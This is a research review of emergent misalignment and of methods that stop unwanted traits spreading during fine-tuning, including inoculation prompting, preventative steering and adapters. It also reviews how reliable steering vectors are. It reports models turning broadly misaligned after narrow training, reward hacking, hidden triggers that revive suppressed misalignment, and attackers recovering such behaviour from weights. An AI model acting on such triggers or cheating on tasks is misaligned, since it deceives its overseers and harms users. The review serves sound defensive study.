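Suppose the online shop fine-tunes a model on a thousand formal replies from its old support team, which almost never offered a refund. The shop wants the model to learn the formal tone but not the reluctance to offer refunds. Deleting the faulty replies wouldn't work, because nearly every reply shows both traits. Researchers have developed several ways to separate such traits during training. Much of this work responds to a stranger side effect, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts to behave badly in many others.

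### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, described this effect. The training data was 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the reply did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

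The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", which a well-behaved model answers harmlessly. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

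Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on either dataset showed almost no broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone does not seem to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request provides an innocent reason for writing insecure code, which is missing when nobody asked for it.

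The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were the most affected models in the original study. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Kaczér and colleagues measured 0.1 per cent misaligned answers before fine-tuning, 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code, 19.8 per cent after bad medical advice and 25.3 per cent after bad legal advice.

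In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about subjects from car maintenance to personal finance, and when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. All of this data was synthetic. With ordinary data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

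### An internal direction behind the effect

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They compared how active each of its 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the thousand whose activity had increased most. Ten of these affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

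Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers mostly acceptable again. The feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss by making the flawed code or advice more probable, but it also strengthens that character's other habits.

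Later work supports this account in models outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, calculated the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Adding this vector to the original model's activations reproduced the broad misalignment in several open model families, although the strength of the effect varied with model size and layer. A direction in the model's activations therefore captures much of what the narrow fine-tune teaches, and engineers can measure and adjust it.

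Measuring the toxic persona feature can give an early warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the test questions still detected no misalignment.

### Persona vectors

Finding that feature required a large sparse autoencoder. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instead computed a direction for any character trait from a short description of it. A persona vector is a difference in means. The new part is that language models collect all the examples.

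In the version that Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inoculation Adapters*, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and 50 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge then keeps only pairs of coherent answers in which the first shows the trait and the second does not. These pairs supply the two sets of answers for the difference in means.

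Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to screen training data. They projected the training replies onto the vector, then subtracted the projection of the model's own replies to the same requests. A large difference predicts that training will strengthen the trait. If the old team's replies average 5 along a vector for refusing refunds and the model's own replies average 2, the shop can see before paying for training that it may make the model refuse more refunds.

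In preventative steering, the engineer adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations at strength $\alpha$ during fine-tuning, then deploys the model without the vector. The more obvious use of a persona vector is to subtract it from the finished model's activations.

### Why pushing towards a trait can stop it being learned

Let $c$ be an activation's component along the unwanted direction. Suppose that $c$ starts at 0 and the training replies are most probable when the later layers receive a value of 3. With steering, those layers receive $c + \alpha$, so a simple version of the loss is

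$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + \alpha - 3)^2$$

Gradient descent changes $c$ in proportion to $3 - c - \alpha$. Without steering, training raises $c$ from 0 to 3, and the model acquires the trait. At $\alpha = 3$, the vector already supplies as much of the trait as the data contain, so $c$ stays at 0 during training and after the vector is removed. At $\alpha = 5$, the vector supplies too much, so training lowers $c$ to −2, and the deployed model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

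*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this pressure while training Qwen2.5-7B on replies from an "evil" persona. Before training, the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation was 0.012. Adding the vector at strength 2 changed the cosine to −0.021, so the data now pushed the model away from the trait. After training, the model's activations lay further from the trait than the original model's, as the toy calculation predicts for an overdose. An LLM judge rated the model 33.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 when it was trained without the vector. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

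To test whether the gradient's direction matters, Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient itself, without adding any vector. When they forced its component along the persona vector to weaken the trait, the trait score after a short training run was 0.5, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. But when they deleted that component, the score was still 89.6. The model can evidently reach the same behaviour in other ways, which the one-dimensional calculation leaves out.

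Preventative steering also failed for some traits. When the training data taught Qwen2.5-7B to make up facts, the vector moved the gradient strongly but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Checking the gradient before training is still useful because it takes little compute, and it correctly predicted that a vector for evil would also protect against sycophancy, while one for sycophancy would do little against evil.

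The method can also block learning that developers want. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil replies in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write in capitals. Without a defence, 99.4 per cent of its letters were capitals, but at strength 2 only 50.8 per cent were. The method can do more harm in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems and raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. With an evil vector at strength 1 the model learned nothing, and at strength 5 its accuracy fell to 38.3 per cent. In this kind of training a model learns from its own answers, so a vector that spoils the answers probably leaves few good ones to reward.

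### Inoculation prompting

A sentence in the prompt can serve the same purpose as the vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the training examples a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune as usual, and leave the prompt out when the model is in use. Wichers and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time.

In the clearest demonstration, Tan and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 two harmless traits by fine-tuning it on short maths questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals even in reply to general chat requests. They repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the new model answered the chat requests in English, still often in capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead produced a model that, without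 the prompt, answered in Spanish in normal type. The Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen2.5-7B.

Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising each trait in the training data is to the model. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1 per cent. The loss is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the weights to make Spanish more likely whatever the prompt. If the system prompt asks for Spanish, the probability may already be 90 per cent and the loss about 0.1, so there is little left to learn about Spanish, while the capitals are as surprising as before.

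This explanation implies that the prompt must call for the trait, and the control experiments support this. Both "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and a description of code with subtle errors reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, but a very similar description that left out the errors did not. In another experiment, a prompt whose effect depended on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact.

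The evil-assistant prompt greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets, including one where the most objectionable content was unpopular tastes in art and music. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, so the prompt limited only how far the behaviour spread. A shop that doesn't want its model to learn to refuse refunds at all would need a training prompt that names that behaviour, such as "You never offer refunds."

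Inoculation prompting and preventative steering differ more than they appear to. In Grant and colleagues' measurements, the prompts lowered the loss on evil replies from 3.70 to 3.36, as the surprise account predicts, whereas the steering vector raised it to 3.97 at the strength they used. Steering could also remove much of a trait that a model already had, while prompts removed little. Neither method is reliably better at preventing a new trait. Their scores were nearly equal on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B the prompts reduced the evil score to 0.9 and the vector reduced it only to 55.8.

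The method has also worked outside small experiments. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, where a model learns to get high scores by cheating on its tasks. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced the resulting broad misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The model still learned to cheat, but this spread less to other behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

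### Blocking a concept or penalising drift

Instead of supplying the unwanted trait, an engineer can make it unavailable during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record how activations differ between the original model and a version fine-tuned on the task.
2. Break the differences down into directions, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
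3. Have a person or a language model read the texts on which each direction is most active, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting the selected directions out of its activations.

If the columns of $Q$ are the selected directions, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to each other, the projection is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

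This projection removes several directions at once, as the earlier one removed a single direction. The later layers never receive the removed components, and no gradient flows back through them, so training has to fit the examples without them. The engineer removes the projection before deployment. The directions then become active again, but the new weights have not learned to rely on them. CAFT depends on finding all the directions that matter. Removing only one may not be enough, since Grant and colleagues found that deleting the gradient along a single persona vector hardly slowed the learning of the trait.

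KL regularisation needs no description of the unwanted trait. It penalises the new model for answering differently from the original on neutral text that has nothing to do with the task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the new and original models' probabilities for the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the original model gives two tokens 50 per cent each and the new one gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the penalty at that position is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The penalty is zero where the two models give the same probabilities.

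The penalty's effect depends on the text used to compute it. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training data itself, where it directly opposes learning the task. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the first four columns give the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after training on each kind of bad data. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless task in which the usual arithmetic symbols had new meanings.

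| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | New arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty on training data | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run. The inoculation prompt did much better on the 32-billion-parameter version. The last row is Kaczér and colleagues' own proposal, which adds 5 per cent ordinary conversations to the training data. They choose conversations to which several deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, because a bad persona would do worst on these. This method also left the narrow bad behaviour intact, which they count as an advantage for a company that sells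 fine-tuning and does not want to interfere with what its customers teach.

Riché and colleagues object to judging methods this way, because if the only trait that spreads is an unwanted one, any method that stops a model from generalising looks good. They give KL regularisation on neutral data as an example. The shop wants formality to spread to questions outside the training data, but a penalty for changing the tone of neutral answers hinders that as much as it hinders the spread of refusals.

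### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt can only call for something that the model is able and willing to do. Riché and colleagues remove this limit by replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train an adapter $B_uA_u$ on examples that show only the unwanted trait. Then they freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter $BA$ on the task data. During this stage an adapted layer computes

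$$W_0x + B_uA_ux + BAx$$

The first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so the second gets little training signal to learn it. The deployed model omits the first adapter and computes $W_0x + BAx$. The shop could train the first adapter on replies that refuse refunds, in any tone. These replies need not resemble the shop's own data, since adapters trained on unrelated text worked about as well as those trained on closely matched text.

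Two variants add a trained gate. In the first, the gate weakens the frozen adapter where that adapter is not needed. In the second, the gate also weakens the task adapter wherever the frozen adapter is strong.

Riché and colleagues compared the three versions with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and KL regularisation in nine setups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from what they count as five families. In every setup, the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait that could both spread, such as answering in French and the misalignment that comes from reckless advice on extreme sports. The plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The first gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. The second kept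 about as much of the wanted traits as undefended training did and suppressed the unwanted ones about as much as steering did. CAFT and KL regularisation did worse on average.

The confidence intervals for these averages are too wide to show how large the advantage is, and Riché and colleagues draw no firm conclusions beyond their nine setups. However, their comparison favoured the older methods in the four setups about emergent misalignment, because they reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors but trained only one plain adapter per setup.

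The case for adapters is stronger in three setups in which prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait:

- Llama 3.1 70B learned from French replies in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model could not use the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter it learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher, even though it had never seen a plain French word in training.
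- Qwen2.5-7B learned from replies in capitals that contained hate speech, which its safety training made it refuse to write.
- Gemma 2 27B, in a version without instruction training, learned from sycophantic replies in capitals. It did not follow system prompts reliably.

Inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods in these setups. Preventative steering worked in two of them, and only the adapters worked against sycophancy in Gemma. A random adapter of the same size had no effect in any of the nine setups, so the benefit comes from the trait the adapter carries.

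An independent test of inoculation adapters was less favourable. Africa and Holmes trained three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless sports advice that also contained historical background, which they wanted the models to keep. The adapters made the bad advice harder to bring back in two of the three models, but they also erased the historical background.

### How a suppressed trait can return

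The main objection to inoculation is that it may make a trait conditional instead of removing it. A model that learns "refuse refunds when the prompt says so" will pass any test without such a prompt but still refuse refunds when given one. Dubiński and colleagues found this problem with several common remedies for emergent misalignment, including some that don't involve inoculation.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversations. The model looked safe in the standard test, where under 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when they used a system prompt with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data.

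Another remedy is to train on good data afterwards. Wang and colleagues cut GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1 per cent with only 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good conversations and still measured a rate of 0.41 per cent with the coding prompt. That remainder is small, but a standard test would miss it because the rate is about ten times lower without the prompt.

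Even one of the original controls, insecure code that users had requested for teaching, can cause misalignment. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when questions were framed as preparation for a class. The same framing had little effect on GPT-4o.

Inoculation prompts leave triggers that are harder to foresee. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a request has a certain format, and inoculated against this with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, the inoculated model almost never identified as Hitler, while a model trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated model nearly always identified as Hitler. It also did so fairly often when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters",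 although the rates differed greatly between training runs. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

If the shop inoculates with "You never offer refunds" and later writes "Never refuse a refund that our policy allows" in its system prompt, the new instruction could bring back the refusals it was meant to prevent.

Riché and Warncke argue in a 2026 LessWrong post that any fixed training prompt has this effect. The model ties whatever it learns to the prompt, so part of the apparent success comes from testing it in a different context. If that were the whole explanation, a meaningless prompt would protect as well as a relevant one, but Grant and colleagues found that neutral and random prompts left 95 and 97 per cent of the evil trait in place. They also found that most of the evil trait remaining after training with a relevant prompt disappeared when the system prompt at test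 time differed from the one in training, so both mechanisms seem to contribute.

Most of these experiments trained a model on text written by another model. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, usually with its reasoning, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training on these reduces later misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the training answers came from another model, 21.6 per cent of later replies under the original prompt were misaligned. When they came from GPT-4.1 itself, 11.6 per cent were, and similar or opposite prompts produced no misaligned replies. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, and adding reasoning reduced misalignment without eliminating it. Production training may therefore leave fewer triggers than the early experiments suggest,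 but developers still have to look for them.

One way to reduce the triggers is to show the model what it should do without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small part of the data (5 per cent in their main tests) that shows only the wanted trait. They repeat these examples to make up a quarter of the training, each time with a prompt that is neutral, is unrelated or forbids the unwanted trait. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. In six combinations of models and traits, this made the unwanted trait rarer under prompts that did not ask for it and preserved more of the wanted trait.

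The shop could do this by writing 50 formal replies that grant refunds. It would have to check them carefully, because bad examples mixed in with the clean ones brought the unwanted trait back. Clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. The model will still refuse refunds if someone asks it to. Another option is to add training examples in which a model reports on itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that combining these with inoculation made models less sensitive to prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

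Africa and Holmes instead make the trigger impossible to type. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The token then serves as the whole inoculation prompt, and they delete it before deployment. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless sports advice using Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, typing a plain English request for such advice produced misaligned answers to 32 per cent of general questions. With Africa and Holmes's method, the figure was 0.1 per cent. Their method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait. The bad behaviour also remains in the weights, and an attacker who had them could search for strings that brought it back in two of the three models.

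Inoculation adapters should leave fewer triggers because the part that evoked the trait is gone. In three setups where inoculation prompts created unexpected triggers, Riché and colleagues found none for the plain adapter, a few weak ones for the first gated version, and clearly visible ones for the second. The gates that preserve more of the wanted trait therefore protect less against triggers. Direct requests could still elicit the unwanted trait after every method and, to a smaller extent, after training on clean data alone.

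Gradient routing comes closer to removing the trait itself. It sends the weight changes from examples marked as bad into separate parameters, which the developer deletes before deployment. In Africa and Holmes's tests, a version called GRAFT left less of the unwanted trait than their own method did, but on two of the three models it also left less of the wanted trait.

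## Whether steering holds when prompts, tasks and goals change

An inoculated model can pass a test under one prompt and show the suppressed trait under another. Steering vectors can fail in a similar way, because an operator builds a vector from one set of texts and then relies on it for new ones. For example, the online shop might build its formality vector from replies about refunds, then rewrite its system prompt and start using the assistant for letters to couriers.

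### How far a vector moves each answer

Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test of this. Most of their 40 datasets came from a collection of questions a language model had written to test another model's character. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved." Each question has two answers, one of which shows the trait being tested. They computed a difference-in-means steering vector from 40 per cent of each dataset's questions and tested it on another 50 per cent. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

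Let $m$ be the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the probability of the answer with the trait divided by the probability of the other answer. Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the results by least squares. They define steerability as the slope of that line. The seven strengths add up to 0 and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

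$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

A slope of 2 means that raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the answer with the trait by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the slope is negative, adding more of the vector makes that answer less likely.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over many questions. Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each question separately and found a wide range in every dataset, including negative values. A negative slope means that steering moved the model the wrong way, and they call such questions anti-steerable. On several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes for corrigibility formed a single cluster around a high median. Datasets with a low median, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, more often had two clusters, and sometimes one was negative.

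The answer format explains part of this. A vector might add 1 to the log-odds of the answer with the trait and also, for an unrelated reason, add 2 to the log-odds of answering A. The slope is then 3 when A is the answer with the trait and −1 when B is. The average slope of 1 looks like a modest success, although the vector steers the model away from the trait on half of the questions. The bias towards a letter or word that remained even with balanced training examples has this effect. It accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little of it in others. A shop that steers free text has no answer letters to bias, but some other feature of its customers' questions could have the same effect unnoticed.

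Some traits hardly responded to steering. A new search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst nearly always found the same layer, so a poor choice of layer was not the reason. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small or poor in quality, that the model may not represent these traits as directions, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model treats separately.

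### New prompts and opposing instructions

To test new prompts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans," either in the system message or before the user's question. In two of their four tests, they built the vector from prompts without such a sentence and applied it to prompts with one in the user's message. In the other two, they built it with a system message that encouraged the trait and applied it where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

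Traits that steered well under the original prompts usually steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept the same order. Average steerability still fell under the new prompts, especially for Qwen. The rankings were also similar across the two models, with correlations of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the new ones. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the choice of trait and examples than on the choice of model.

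Steerability can fall after a change of prompt because the new prompt makes the model harder to steer with any vector, or because the old vector no longer fits. Tan and colleagues isolate the second cause with a ratio they call relative steerability:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{slope of the old vector under the new prompt}}{\text{slope of a newly built vector under the new prompt}}$$

If the old vector has a slope of 1.2 and a new one would have a slope of 1.5, the ratio is 0.8, so the shop loses a fifth of the possible effect by keeping the old vector.

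This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts. This is a problem for operators, who mostly use steering to get behaviour that a model does not show by itself. But the correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, and account for only about 7 and 21 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Changes in unsteered behaviour were more strongly related to the direction of the vectors. The more a new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less the vector built under it resembled the old one in direction, with correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen.

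If the new system prompt changes the tone of the shop's replies, the shop should at least consider rebuilding the formality vector. This takes little compute because the vector is a difference in means.

### Predicting reliability from the examples

An operator would like to know whether a steering vector will be reliable before spending time testing it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) and a related master's thesis by Joschka Braun, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the activations used to build the vector. Braun applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 two-answer datasets of the same kind.

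One useful sign is directional agreement. Each pair of examples gives its own difference $d_i$ between the activation with the trait and the one without it, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

In the toy model, the two pairs of replies differ by (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 2), and the average difference is (2, −1, 1). The cosines between each difference and the average are 0.82 and 0.99, so the agreement, which is their mean, is about 0.90. Braun found that datasets with higher agreement produced more reliable vectors. If the differences point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well.

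The other sign is how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. One measure of this is the discriminability index, the distance between the two groups' means along $v$ divided by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

In the toy model, the dot products with $v$ are 3 and 9 for the formal replies and 1 and −1 for the casual ones. The means are 6 and 0 and the standard deviations are 3 and 1, so the separation, $d'$, is about 2.7. Datasets with better separation were also easier to steer reliably.

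An operator can use both measures to reject a bad set of examples without generating any text. Good scores do not show that a vector works, since inverted vectors such as the toy one can score well on both.

Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is too simple to approximate the trait. Mixed or mislabelled examples would also lower agreement and separation, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the problem lies in the model or the dataset.

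Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same traits. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and a trait hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. This qualifies the advice to rebuild a vector after every change of prompt, since the new vector may be very different from the old one but steer no better.

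### From short questions to summaries, emails and reasoning

Changing the task usually alters more of the text than adding a sentence does. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, using traits close to what the shop wants. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, including a formal tone, emojis and rhyme, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They followed the recipe for persona vectors, with general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher.

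Even on these general questions, some styles barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the ten least steerable. A constant vector applied to every token suits styles like formal tone, which affect a whole reply in much the same way, better than styles like rhyme, which matter mainly at the ends of lines.

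Subbiah and colleagues then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails, each based on a source document. Many styles became much weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising text under headings transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger, perhaps because a summary is already short. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers to general questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The results are somewhat encouraging for the shop's formal letters, but the shop would still need to test them.

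Results were more encouraging for a trait that concerns reasoning. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often pick the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. The researchers built vectors meant to make models acknowledge the cue. They varied the cue on one dataset of difficult science questions, GPQA, and varied the dataset with the professor's opinion as the cue.

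Only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to steering. With the professor's opinion as the cue, steering raised its acknowledgement rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on GPQA. A vector built with one cue or dataset worked about as well in a new setting as a vector built for that setting. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the steerability of the new setting (0.87 when the cue changed and 0.97 when the dataset changed) but only weakly with that of the original setting (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen3.5 9B, even vectors from datasets on which steering had no effect increased acknowledgement on GPQA.

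Measurement noise inflates the two high correlations because Nguyen and colleagues compared each transferred vector with the new setting's own vector on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, though halving the sample also added noise. They also chose the layer separately for each setting, which may partly explain the differences between settings.

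Their distinction between whether steering works on a task at all and whether a vector transfers to it helps interpret failures. If a vector has no effect on a new task, the task itself may be hard to steer, and a new vector built from examples of that task may not help.

Steering moved some answers the wrong way here too. With the professor's cue on GPQA, it made Gemma-3 12B start mentioning the cue in 22 per cent of answers but stop mentioning it in another 16 per cent, a net gain of 6 points. Side effects were moderate. Accuracy fell by at most 7 points, and looping or incoherent reasoning became 2 to 3 points more common on average.

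Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering drew the model's attention to the cue, which could have made it follow the cue more often. On GPQA, Gemma-3 12B chose the suggested answer in 71 per cent of cases before steering and 70 per cent after. When it chose the suggested answer, the share of cases in which it did not mention the cue fell from 48 to 42 per cent on GPQA and from 31 to 5 per cent on MMLU.

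### Several traits at once

The shop may want letters that are formal, brief and warm. Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of applying two style vectors together, again on the general questions. They added the two after removing from the second any component along the first; applied them at different layers; averaged them at their individually tuned strengths; or scaled both to length 1, averaged them and multiplied the result by a shared strength. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100. A style steered alone scored about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

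| Method | Style, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Style, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method's style score fell by at least 15 points, and only the methods that used unit vectors kept the text coherent. One style also often dominated the other. When four styles were applied to summaries and emails, most methods expressed them weakly or not at all.

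For the unit-vector methods, some of this decline comes from the averaging itself. If $n$ unit vectors are perpendicular, their average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a component of $1/n$ along each of them. At a fixed shared strength $\alpha$, two styles get a push of $\alpha/2$ each and four get $\alpha/4$, while the total push shrinks from $0.71\alpha$ to $0.5\alpha$. The smaller total push would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added styles. They suggest that the shared strength probably needs to grow with the number of vectors, but they did not tune it for each number. Adding vectors at full strength avoids weakening each one, but it often pushes the activations so far that the text breaks down (first two rows).

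Gurgurov and colleagues avoided much of this conflict by training their gates for a language and a behaviour together. Without gates, the shop could similarly build one vector from examples that combine formality, brevity and warmth, but it would need a new vector each time it changed one of the three.

### What a model reports and what it does

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether a steered model can be reliably evaluated by asking it about itself. They gave four open models of seven to eight billion parameters two games of chance and two questionnaires. In one game, the player turns over cards for points but risks hitting a losing card. In the other, the player earns more with each pump of a balloon that may burst. One questionnaire measures broad personality traits, and the other asks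 about willingness to take specific risks.

They built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups, and applied each vector at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors, and counted it only if the result exceeded 3.5. The table gives median effects on this scale.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour in games | Questionnaires |
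|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

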